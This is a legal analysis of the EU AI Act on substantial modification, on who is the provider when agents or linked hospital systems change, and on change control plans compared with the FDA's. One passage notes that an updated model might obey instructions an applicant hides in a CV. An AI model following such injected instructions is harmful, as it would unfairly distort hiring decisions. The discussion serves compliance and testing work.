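Responsibility can also become unclear without an agent, when several ordinary systems depend on one another. Schnurr's example is a large hospital that uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors along its surgical pathway. Each has passed a conformity assessment and works acceptably by itself. The hospital has linked them through its clinical information system, so one system's output becomes another's input.

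System A estimates a new patient's risk of dying within 30 days or suffering a major complication, which helps physicians plan the operation. System B, part of the anaesthesia workstation, monitors vital signs and suggests how much anaesthetic to give, with more caution for patients System A has rated high-risk. After the operation, System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It also uses System A's rating, setting looser alarm thresholds for low-risk patients than for high-risk ones so that staff do not start to ignore constant alarms. System D uses System C's estimated probability of deterioration to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

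The vendor of System A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared this type of update in advance in a change control plan, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But it changes the distribution of System A's scores, so Systems B and C may be receiving inputs outside the range on which their vendors validated them. System C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

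A hypothetical patient shows how a more accurate score can lead to worse care. Suppose System A rates anyone with a 30-day mortality risk of 10% or more as high-risk. Before the update, it gave an 82-year-old man a score of 12%. It now gives him 8%, which is closer to his true risk, so System C applies the looser threshold to him. System C's vendor tested that threshold on patients whom the old version of System A had scored below 10%, few of whom were as frail as he is. If his condition worsens, the alarm may come later than it would have before the update. System D may also recommend moving him out of intensive care, because System C reports a low probability of deterioration.

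It is hard to say where the modification took place. System A changed, but as planned, and it still does what its documentation describes. System C behaves differently, but its software and settings are the same, and the Act's definition of a substantial modification requires a change to the system. One could argue that the new scores put System C outside the conditions its vendor assessed, but that would make the vendor responsible for another company's update.

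The risk changed in the pathway as a whole, which nobody had assessed as a single system. If the pathway were one system, the update to System A would be a change to it, and System A's control plan would probably not cover the effects on the other three. The Commission's single-system rule suggests treating the pathway this way, but the rule appears in its remarks on Annex III uses, and medical devices come under the product route. Schnurr leaves the question open and asks the AI Office for guidance on where to locate a modification when the risk comes from the interaction of several systems.

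The vendors may not know there is a problem. Schnurr finds that the Act provides little guidance on how companies along the chain should tell each other about modifications. Article 72 requires a provider to monitor its high-risk system after release, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. System C's vendor might therefore be expected to notice the worse alarms, but it would have to look for the cause in a product it does not control.

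### Who should answer

Bisconti and colleagues argue that if an employee uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, someone must be the provider of a high-risk system, and that this should be the agent's provider. That provider designs the planning software, decides what the agent may do by default and can block actions for every customer at once, all of which it can do more effectively than a customer can.

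The weakness of this answer is that the maker does not know where its agent will work. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that even the developers of the underlying models cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with a particular combination of agent architecture, tools and environment. If every maker were responsible for every possible use, almost any capable office agent would be high-risk.

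Nannini and colleagues describe two options for companies that sell general agent platforms. They can exclude uses in employment, credit or healthcare by contract and by technical means, or they can build for the most demanding use that is reasonably foreseeable. The second option may not be available yet, as the paper also concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

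In some cases, the better candidate for provider is whoever connected the tools, which may be an outside contractor or the employer's own IT department. Connecting an agent to an applicant database is a deliberate act that happens on a specific date and usually leaves a record, so it is easier to prove than a change of purpose. It is also often the step that makes the high-risk action possible. But the argument depends on the tool, because access to an applicant database suggests a recruitment purpose, while access to email and a calendar suggests almost nothing. A contractor that installs an email connector does not control what the customer later asks the agent to do, so it would be hard to justify treating the contractor as the provider of a recruitment system.

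The deployer, the employer in the vacancy example, knows the context best. It can withdraw permissions, and its manager made the request. Article 25(1)(c) already covers deployers that change a system's purpose, so treating the deployer as the provider would require the least extension of the existing text. The objection is that a provider's duties require knowledge a deployer usually lacks, such as how the agent was tested and where it fails. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, and that this can undermine safety when the responsible party has little practical control.

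The AI Omnibus was meant to reduce this gap. When a customer becomes the new provider, the amended Article 25(2) requires the original provider to hand over sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, as a careful provider will have done. An employer whose agent starts doing recruitment work could then have all the duties of a provider and no right to the original provider's help under that paragraph, though a supplier's separate duties under Article 25(4) might still apply.

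The last candidate is whoever orchestrates the chain by deciding which systems run and how the output of one feeds the next. In the hospital pathway, that is the hospital. It can see all four systems at work, whereas each vendor may know only its own product and its inputs, so the hospital is best placed to retest the whole pathway after an update. Treating the pathway as a single system also implies that it has a provider, and the hospital is the obvious choice because it put the parts together.

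However, the Act has no separate role for an orchestrator. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act specifies in advance. A hospital that bought four assessed products would have to validate them together, probably without access to the vendors' models or test data. Some hospitals might leave their systems unconnected instead, and patients would lose any benefit of connecting them. With agents, the answer can fail completely, because one agent may select and call another while it works, without any person having arranged the chain.

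None of the four candidates fits every case. In the vacancy example, the employer is the most plausible provider, because its manager asked for recruitment and it controlled the permissions. That changes if the maker supplied a ready-made connection to applicant databases or advertised the agent to recruiters. In the inbox example, the Act's current text may not make anyone the provider of a high-risk system. Divided duties suit the hospital's case better, with each vendor responsible for its own product and the hospital for testing the combination, but the Act does not clearly require the hospital to do that testing.

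Until the Commission settles these questions, companies can reduce the problem by controlling what an agent does. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They also propose sorting each action while the agent is running, by domain, business process and type of decision, and giving it the legal and risk labels of its category. If the office agent proposed to reject an applicant, the software could recognise the action as part of recruitment and stop it, or refer it to a person with the authority to decide. This check would make the agent much less likely to take a recruitment decision that nobody intended it to take, though it would not settle the agent's legal status.

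## Substantial modification of a system already classed as high-risk

A CV-ranking tool sold as high-risk has an assessed version that later versions can be compared with, unlike an office agent that gradually comes to be used for recruitment. If somebody changes the tool, the main question is whether the change is a "substantial modification". If it is, the tool must undergo a new assessment, and a different company may become responsible for it.

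### The definition in Article 3(23)

A substantial modification is a change to an AI system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the AI Omnibus did not change this definition.

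A change counts as foreseen if the provider's assessment covered it, not if a customer might reasonably have expected it. If the provider described yearly retraining in the assessment and tested its effects, it can retrain later without a new assessment. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because the scope of the first assessment determines who bears the burden of later ones. A provider that assesses its tool only for entry-level shop jobs saves money initially, but a customer that wants to use it to rank accountants may have to pay for its own assessment.

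The word "affected" is harder to interpret. The high-risk requirements include accuracy, so on a literal reading an update that cuts the error rate from 12% to 8% affects compliance just as much as one that raises it from 8% to 12%. A narrower reading would cover only changes that could make the system fall short of the Act's requirements. For future guidance, Schnurr proposes as criteria new functions that bring new or greater risks, and changes in behaviour that "significantly" affect performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. Article 3(23) does not contain the word "significantly", but without a similar limit almost every update to a product built on a language model would be a substantial modification.

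A change of intended purpose counts as a substantial modification even if accuracy and risk stay the same. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", so if the provider described the purpose narrowly, a fairly small change in how the system is used can alter it.

Under Article 43(4) and Recital 128, a substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, even if the original provider made the change. If a customer made the change and the system remains high-risk, the customer becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b). If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance are not substantial modifications. According to Schnurr, the definition covers changes that lower risk as well as those that raise it. A vendor that removes the ranking function and leaves only an interview calendar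 may have substantially modified its tool and taken it out of the high-risk category.

### The older product-safety tests

The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product safety law, which has long needed a rule for when an upgraded machine counts as a new one. Under the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a non-binding manual on EU product rules, a changed product must meet three criteria to count as new. First, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. Second, the nature of the hazard must change or the level of risk must rise. Third, somebody must supply the changed product, or put it into service if the relevant law covers that. The guide has a parallel test for software and treats updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

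On paper, the AI Act is stricter than the Blue Guide, under which a new purpose matters only if the hazard also changes or the risk rises. A vendor that extends its tool from shop jobs to warehouse jobs may have added no risk, but it has changed the purpose for which the tool was assessed.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, turns the Blue Guide's approach into binding law. Article 3(16) defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. Because the AI Omnibus moved machinery under its own sector's rules, this test will probably apply instead of the AI Act's in most cases involving AI safety components in factory robots.

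The definition closest to Article 3(23) is in the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected devices and software. It covers the same two alternatives, a change that affects compliance or one that alters the assessed purpose. The European Commission published final guidance on the Act with 67 practical examples on 27 July 2026, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding, and the Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

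For software updates, the Commission compares the new version with the original risk assessment. Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises the test as whether the update introduces new threat vectors, enables new attack scenarios or materially alters the risk profile. In the draft on which the Commission consulted earlier in 2026, a dashboard that displays data from factory machines becomes a substantially modified product when an update lets it restart the machines. A chat program that gains group messaging does not, provided the manufacturer assessed that feature at the outset. The amount of code matters little, and the draft counts a "remember me" option that stores login tokens on the user's device as a substantial modification because it brought a risk of token theft that nobody had assessed.

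Security patches are not normally substantial modifications. The final guidance, which Lewis Silkin quotes, exempts a patch that leaves the purpose unchanged and adds no new risk, "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes". According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission amended the final text to explain that a patch may still be substantial if it creates or increases risks in ways the manufacturer had not foreseen, for instance by materially altering data flows or adding interfaces that outsiders can reach.

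The Commission also limits a modifier's responsibility under this law. Addleshaw Goddard reports that if the change does not affect the security of the whole product, the modifier is responsible only for the modified part and the original manufacturer for the rest. Article 25 of the AI Act does not divide responsibility this way, so a retailer that substantially modifies a recruitment tool becomes the provider of the entire tool.

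Schnurr recommends the guidance to the AI Office for its method rather than its thresholds, since the Cyber Resilience Act covers only security. That law may not apply to a screening tool that recruiters open in a web browser, because software that runs remotely is generally outside its scope. Still, two of the guidance's practices would transfer well to the AI Act: judging an update by the risk it adds rather than by its size, and working through examples of updates that do and do not count as substantial modifications.

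### One job-screening tool, five changes

Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for screening job applications. The vendor assessed the tool for ranking outside candidates against a defined competency profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's personnel department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends whether they fit the job.

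Together these changes are very likely substantial, and the move to promotions would probably be enough by itself. Promotion is a separate use in Annex III, and according to Schnurr, a shift from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. There is also a strong case that the video feature is a substantial modification. It leaves the purpose largely unchanged, but the vendor tested the tool on written applications, so nobody knows how well the video analysis works for a candidate with a strong accent or a facial paralysis. If the feature infers emotions from faces or voices, a new assessment would not make it lawful, because the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons.

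**More job roles.** Suppose instead that the retailer extends the tool from shop assistants to every job it advertises, without adding data or functions. Schnurr finds this case ambiguous because the tool stays within the same listed use. But the vendor assessed the tool for a narrower use than recruitment in general, and a ranking that works for shop assistants may fail for accountants, which suggests that the change is a substantial modification.

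A substantial modification under Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, and the retailer may only have uploaded different job descriptions. If that does not change the system, the retailer is using the tool against the vendor's instructions, which breaches its duties as a deployer but does not make it a provider. Article 25(1)(c) does not apply either, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The better reading is probably that the competency profile is part of the system the vendor assessed, so replacing it changes the system, though an authority could reasonably disagree.

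**Yearly retraining on similar data.** The personnel department periodically retrains the model on the most recent twelve months of applications. This is routine maintenance if the vendor's assessment provided for it and the results stay within the limits the vendor set. If the assessment did not mention retraining, whether it counts as a substantial modification depends on the results. Suppose the tool shortlisted 30% of women and 32% of men before retraining, and 24% of women and 34% of men afterwards, from similar pools of applicants. The kind of data and the purpose are the same, but the gap between the groups has grown from two percentage points to ten. The Act sets no numerical limit, but it would be hard to argue that this change leaves compliance unaffected. The retailer can detect such a change only if it measures the gap after each retraining.

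**Changed scoring weights.** The department uses the vendor's own settings page to adjust the weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. No code or training data changes, and the vendor evidently expected customers to use the page, but it may not have assessed every setting the page allows. If the vendor tested weights for work experience between 10% and 40%, its assessment covers a customer that chooses 30% but not one that chooses 90%, which pushes people returning from parental leave down the ranking. Lowering the cut-off usually does less harm, because more applicants reach a human recruiter. The case is harder when the vendor tested only the default settings but let customers choose any others, because a customer could then substantially modify the tool by moving a slider and have no reason to suspect it.

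If the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version that significantly changes the tool's predictive accuracy, the only question is whether it needs a new assessment, since it is already the provider. It probably does, unless the first assessment covered such replacements, because nearly every test result in the file describes the old model. The vendor's best counterargument is that the newer model is more accurate, so the risk has fallen. That argument would work under the Blue Guide if the vendor could show that no group of applicants is worse off. It may fail under the literal wording of Article 3(23), because better accuracy is also an effect on compliance. A separate test determines whether changes to the model itself create duties for a new model provider.

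### Prompts, data sources, tools and filters

Schnurr groups possible changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, or the organisation that uses the system. In products built on a language model, changes outside the model are the easiest to make and probably the most common. The same kind of change can be trivial or substantial, depending on how it affects the ranking. The table applies the test to the retailer's tool, assuming the vendor's assessment did not provide for any of these changes.

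| Change | Probably routine | Probably substantial |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Asking for shorter explanations | Telling the model to prefer applicants without career gaps |
| Retrieval (documents the model can look up) | Refreshing the retailer's job descriptions | Adding applicants' social media profiles |
| Tools | A calendar for booking interviews after a recruiter has chosen | Letting the system send rejections by itself |
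| Safety filters | Blocking offensive wording in the explanations | Removing a filter that hides applicants' age and nationality |

The examples on system prompts show why the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A one-line instruction about career gaps alters the ranking of thousands of people, and many of those it disadvantages would be parents and people who have been ill. Companies that review code carefully may let a product manager edit the prompt without similar review. If the assessment file does not include the prompt's exact wording, nobody can use it to tell that the prompt has changed.

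Adding tools can weaken human oversight even if the ranking stays the same. Schnurr's list of changes that may affect compliance includes functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously. If the retailer's system only ranks applicants, a recruiter can correct a bad ranking before anyone loses an opportunity. If the system also sends the rejections, the recruiter may learn of the mistake only when someone complains.

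Changes to filters are less predictable than they appear in the table. Tightening a filter resembles applying a security patch, and under the approach in the Cyber Resilience Act guidance it would usually count as maintenance. But a stricter filter may block legitimate material. For example, a filter that removes every sentence mentioning disability, to prevent discrimination, could delete five years of work for a disability charity from an applicant's CV. A vendor should therefore repeat its tests of ranking quality after tightening a filter as well as after loosening one.

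Organisational changes fit the definition worst. Suppose recruiters used to read every application that the tool ranked low, and the retailer now has them read one in twenty. The high-risk requirements include human oversight, and the applicants are clearly worse protected, but the software is the same, and a staffing decision is hard to describe as a change to an AI system. However, the retailer may well be breaching its own duty as a deployer to oversee the tool properly, so the applicants would still have some protection.

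### Many small updates

A vendor's successive updates can make a system very different from the assessed version, even if no single update looks substantial. Suppose a recruitment tool matched expert recruiters' judgements in 90% of cases at the first assessment, and each quarterly update lowers that figure by half a percentage point. Each update would look minor compared with the previous version, but after two years the figure would be 86%.

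Article 3(23) partly answers this. It refers to the initial conformity assessment, which suggests that each new version should be compared with the one in the original file rather than last quarter's. On this reading, the vendor must at some point accept that the latest small update affects compliance. But the definition refers to "a change", in the singular, so a vendor could argue that a half-point loss is never enough.

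Schnurr proposes periodically reassessing whether a series of smaller updates, none of them substantial alone, has added up to a substantial modification. Everyday updates could then stay outside the regime. He considers this proportionate because a very broad reading of the rule would discourage companies from improving their systems. He acknowledges that reassessments would add to the compliance burden and leaves open how often they should happen.

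The burden of reassessment is uncertain. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing a system or model into compliance with the Act could cost up to €400,000, or add up to 17% to development costs. These are upper estimates for full compliance, and a reassessment that reused most of the file should cost much less. That cost would hardly affect a large vendor, but it might affect a small company with one product. Some of CERRE's corporate members might have to carry out such reassessments. Schnurr's preference for a light rule on individual updates is in their interest, although the backstop he suggests is not.

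Without a safeguard, the costs give companies a reason to split a large update into smaller ones. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and expect some firms to respond to the AI Act this way. For example, a vendor could replace its ranking method in six monthly releases and describe each as maintenance.

A simple form of reassessment would partly prevent this. The vendor could keep the tests from its first assessment, rerun them after every update, and set a limit on the total change from the original results. In the example, a limit of two points would stop the vendor after the fifth update. However, a fixed set of test applications gradually goes out of date, and a vendor that tunes its model to pass the old tests may stop noticing problems with new applicants. The vendor would have to replace some of the test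 material from time to time, and the new results would then not be fully comparable with the original ones.

### Live tests on real applicants

Software companies often test an update by sending a small share of users to the new version and comparing the results, a practice known as A/B testing. If the screening tool handles 20,000 applications a month and the vendor routes 5% of them to an updated model, the new version ranks 1,000 applicants a month before anyone has decided to release it.

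The vendor might rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the AI Act until a system reaches the market. According to Schnurr, an A/B test inside an existing service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The research reading is weak for the screening tool because Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions" and the 1,000 applicants are competing for actual jobs.

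If the update is routine, the vendor does not need the exemption, since it could give the new version to all 20,000 applicants without a new assessment. If the update would be a substantial modification, the vendor can assess the new version first, which defeats much of the purpose of an early test, or use Article 60, which lets providers of high-risk systems test them in real conditions without placing them on the market. That route requires a testing plan, registration, supervision by the market surveillance authority and the informed consent of the people involved. The AI Omnibus extended this route to AI in Annex I products.

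Consent is awkward in recruitment because an applicant who wants the job may feel unable to refuse. Those who do refuse may differ from the rest, which distorts the comparison. A vendor can avoid most of the harm by running the new model on the same applications without showing its rankings to recruiters, so that no applicant loses an interview because of the test. This may still count as real-world testing, because it uses real people's data outside a laboratory.

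Schnurr warns against limits on tests with real users that are so strict they make high-risk systems worse, because such tests are one of the main ways providers find problems before a wide release. He also wants guidance to ensure that the tests do not expose people to harm. Article 60 has no equivalent for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk, so whether the Act applies at all to their public leaderboards, previews for selected customers and similar trials depends on the meaning of Article 2(8). Businesses have asked the Commission to explain the research exemptions, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

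### Systems sold before the deadline

The vendor of an older tool may not need a new assessment, because Article 111(2) exempts systems released before the high-risk rules apply until their design changes significantly. A vendor that replaces the model in its screening tool in November 2027, just before the rules for Annex III uses begin to apply, keeps the exemption, but one that does so in January 2028 may lose it.

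The threshold is hard to apply because these older systems may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be no file showing which changes the provider foresaw. The AI Omnibus did not entirely settle the matter. Its recitals tie the exemption to a design that "remains unchanged", but two sentences later they require full compliance only after a "significant change". Providers will prefer the second phrase, which is also more workable because even a security fix changes a design in some way.

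Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, and refers to changes in "design or intended purpose". Article 111(2) mentions only design. If the retailer in Schnurr's example started using an exempt tool for promotions in 2029 without altering it, the exemption would seem to end under the recital but continue under the article. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a condition to it, so the retailer could argue that the exemption continues, but could not safely rely on that argument.

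EU medical-device law has a similar transitional rule, and regulators have published guidance with a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. Schnurr recommends this guidance as a model for Article 3(23). It may be an even better model for Article 111(2), because regulators wrote it for devices that had reached the market under older rules.

The exemption also gives vendors a reason to leave old systems unchanged. Suppose a vendor learns in 2029 that its exempt tool ranks applicants over 50 too low. Retraining the model would fix the problem but might count as a significant change, which would require a quality management system, full documentation and a conformity assessment. Doing nothing would keep the tool exempt, although discrimination law would still apply. Guidance could remove this incentive by treating a correction that only reduces risk as maintenance,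 much as the Commission does with security patches.

Vendors that depend on another company's language model may be unable to keep their systems unchanged. If that company withdraws the version they use, they have to switch to another, and a new underlying model is one of the changes most likely to end the exemption.

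## Changes approved in advance

A provider can state in its first conformity assessment what it will change later, how it will test each change and how far the results may move. Updates within those limits are then not substantial modifications. A vendor that has to replace the language model inside its recruitment tool, for example, is in a better position if the first assessment covered the replacement. The AI Act deals with such declarations in a few lines, while the US medical-device regulator has a detailed procedure for them.

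### Systems that go on learning

The second paragraph of Article 43(4) sets the conditions for changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must have determined the changes at the initial conformity assessment and described them in its technical documentation under point 2(f) of Annex IV, as *Article 43.4* on the compliance reference myctrl.tools shows. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the provider must also have assessed the changes, so listing them is not enough.

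The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A tool that adjusts its rankings every night in response to recruiters' feedback clearly fits that description. A model that its vendor retrains by hand once a year fits less well, but the vendor can rely on the general definition in Article 3(23) instead.

Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act does not specify how detailed the declaration must be. A sentence such as "we will retrain the model regularly to improve performance" names a change but sets no limits on it, so an authority could not use it to tell whether a later version was covered. A usable declaration for the retailer's screening tool from the previous section might look like this.

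| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Change | Yearly retraining on new applications for entry-level retail jobs, with no new types of data |
| Test | 2,000 past applications that expert recruiters have judged and the model has never seen |
| Limits | At least 88% agreement with the recruiters (90% at first assessment); a gap of at most four percentage points between the shares of men and women shortlisted |
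| If a test fails | Keep the old version and record the result |
| Release | Tell customers what changed and keep the old version ready for use |

These limits would rule out the retraining that widened the gap between men and women to ten points. They would also stop a series of small losses from adding up, because the vendor measures agreement against the first assessment.

The weakness is that the vendor of a recruitment tool does its own conformity assessment, so no outsider has to approve the declaration before the vendor relies on it. A vendor could be tempted to allow a gap of 15 points and claim that it had foreseen every later result. That should not protect the vendor, because the assessment has to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements, and limits that let the system fail them would make the original assessment defective. But an authority might not read the file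 until something had gone wrong.

### The American change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a manufacturer's plan for changing a medical device before the manufacturer makes the changes. Without such a plan, a manufacturer normally has to make a new submission to the agency before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining an AI model can be such a change. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first of these plans, called predetermined change control plans, emerged as early as 2020. Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if it is consistent with an authorised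 plan.

FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, is not binding. The current version dates from 2025, and an earlier final version from 2024 sets out a plan in three parts.

The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer states how often it will make them, whether they will be automatic or manual, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's copy will adapt to local patients. The agency will consider automatic updates, but suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them.

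The **modification protocol** describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It also sets in advance the acceptance criteria that each change must meet. Test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol keep the risks under control.

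The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and may authorise the device alone if the manufacturer withdraws a plan with unresolved problems. Before a later update, the manufacturer checks that the plan lists the change and that its staff have followed the protocol. If so, it documents and releases the update. A manufacturer that releases a significant change outside the plan, without a new submission, risks seizure of the device or an injunction. A manufacturer does not breach an authorised plan by leaving it unused.

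A plan cannot change a device's intended use. The agency also believes it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would remain safe after a change to its indications for use, which describe the condition and the patients it is for. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding a claim about a subgroup of the patients already covered. Healthcare Dive describes one of the agency's examples, in which a manufacturer retrains an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms without worsening its other performance. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

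Section 515C also limits drift between devices. Many American devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. The AI Act has no similar rule, apart from the reference to the "initial" assessment in its definition of substantial modification.

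### Retraining a skin-lesion classifier

Suppose a program flags possible melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. Its plan allows retraining on new photographs from the same type of camera. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas the program flags, must be at least 90% overall and at least 85% each for patients with lighter skin and patients with darker skin. Specificity, the share of harmless lesions it leaves unflagged, must be at least 80%. The test set contains 600 melanomas, 500 on lighter skin and 100 on darker skin.

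| Version | Flagged, lighter skin | Flagged, darker skin | Flagged, all | Specificity | Meets the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 465 (93%) | 86 (86%) | 551 (91.8%) | 82% | Yes |
| Retrained on all new photographs | 485 (97%) | 82 (82%) | 567 (94.5%) | 84% | No |
| Retrained with extra photographs of darker skin | 475 (95%) | 90 (90%) | 565 (94.2%) | 83% | Yes |

The first retrained version finds 16 more melanomas than the original and raises fewer false alarms, but it misses four more melanomas on darker skin. The manufacturer could have released it if there were only an overall target. Because there is also a minimum for each group, the manufacturer has to go back and collect more data.

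Even the last version leaves the true sensitivity uncertain. If the program finds 90 of 100 melanomas, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 94%, and the lower end is below the floor. If it finds 360 of 400, the interval runs from about 87% to 93%. The protocol therefore has to state how many cases each group needs and whether the floor applies to the observed sensitivity or to the lower end of the interval. Applying it to the lower end protects patients better, but can block a real improvement for a small group because there are too few cases to prove it.

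Data for such tests can be scarce. At a February 2026 workshop held by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), DeepX AI presented a real skin-lesion tool. According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, reliable performance across demographic groups may take ten times as much data as Britain has. DeepX wanted a plan that would let it correct performance gaps between groups as data arrived. Participants supported the idea in principle but warned that synthetic images could amplify bias.

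*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that a manufacturer made under an authorised plan to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The manufacturer also checked that performance in each subgroup fell no more than an allowed margin below the prior version's. If each update is compared only with the version before it, a subgroup's performance could still fall a little each time, so a fixed minimum for each subgroup is safer.

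### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan for pre-approved changes. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where large collections of labelled images probably make it easier to define a test in advance.

These figures do not show what the plans permit or how often manufacturers use them. The agency recommends that a device's public summary include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance an update must reach. Only 26 of the 168 summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, so for most devices an outsider would struggle to tell whether the manufacturer could have set a minimum performance level for each racial or ethnic group.

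*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that American manufacturers' experience suggests how flexible a plan can be depends on what the regulator will accept. One of the paper's five authors works for Philips, a device maker with an interest in more flexible rules. The claim fits the regulator's preference for a few specific changes, but it does not show that the regulator rejects reasonable ones.

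### Two sets of rules for European devices

Under current EU rules, an update to the skin-lesion program may be a substantial modification under the AI Act and a significant change under the Medical Device Regulation, and can trigger a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues write that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. Such a model can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

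Schnurr recommends MDCG 2020-3 as a model for the AI Act. This guidance on software changes comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts. Khan and Saeed note that it covers only devices that still rely on certificates from before the Medical Device Regulation.

MDCG 2020-3 also works differently from an American plan. Manufacturers use it to identify changes that are not significant, which they can make freely. The FDA's plans cover significant changes, which a manufacturer can make because the agency has already examined the method. Lists of minor changes would help a vendor that wants to adjust a button or fix a bug, but a vendor that wants to retrain its model every year needs something closer to a plan.

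In 2025 the same group and the EU's AI Board published guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the two laws apply together. It explains how a manufacturer can cover the AI Act's requirements within the device's conformity assessment. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers still have to meet both sets of requirements.

The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to add predetermined change control plans to device law, and the proposal was still in the legislative process in August 2026. Freyer and colleagues welcome it but want guidance on how to write the plans, and on what evidence and monitoring the authorities would expect for changes the plans don't cover. Until device law recognises such plans, a manufacturer could satisfy Article 43(4) of the AI Act and still need a new assessment of the same update under the Medical Device Regulation.

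The AI Omnibus may reduce some of this duplication. It lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection, and the Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. Britain has no formal rules on change control plans yet, though the MHRA supports their use.

### Models that somebody else updates

Unlike the maker of the skin-lesion program, the recruitment vendor planning for a new language model can't describe the next version, because the model's developer decides what goes into it and when to release it. A plan to adopt whatever the developer releases next hardly describes a specific change. A company that only uses the vendor's tool may not even know which model it contains.

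One approach is to fix the tests and let the model change, provided each new version passes the same tests as the old one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies obtain authorisation, compares such a plan to "test-driven development", with the regulator approving the tests beforehand. This works best when the task is narrow. If a new model ranks 2,000 test applications as well as its predecessor, that is useful evidence. But the new model may also be better at following instructions, including any that an applicant has hidden in a CV, and the old tests would miss this if the vendor had not included such a CV.

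The MHRA's workshop considered the question for a tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' records for clinicians. Participants thought that a manufacturer could probably refine prompts under a plan if the results stayed within set limits, and that adding trusted reference documents would need a structured evaluation. They expected that switching to another version of the underlying model would usually fall outside a plan. The MHRA stresses that these views are not its policy, but they give some indication of which changes regulators and manufacturers may accept under a plan.

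Testing is harder for such a tool because it can produce different summaries of the same record. A test that accepts only one correct output would reject harmless variations in wording. The manufacturer has to run each record through the tool several times and measure errors that matter to patients, such as invented facts, missing allergies or misplaced emphasis. Participants also wanted manufacturers to specify in their plans when they would return to an earlier version. Returning may be impossible if the model's developer has withdrawn that version.

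Companies can control some model changes through contracts. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. It has also proposed running the same test every night to detect when a developer changes a model without notice. Manufacturers have more control if they run an openly available model on their own servers, since nobody else can replace it, but they then have to maintain it. These measures give the manufacturer time to test the next version or apply for a new assessment, though they don't make that version predictable.

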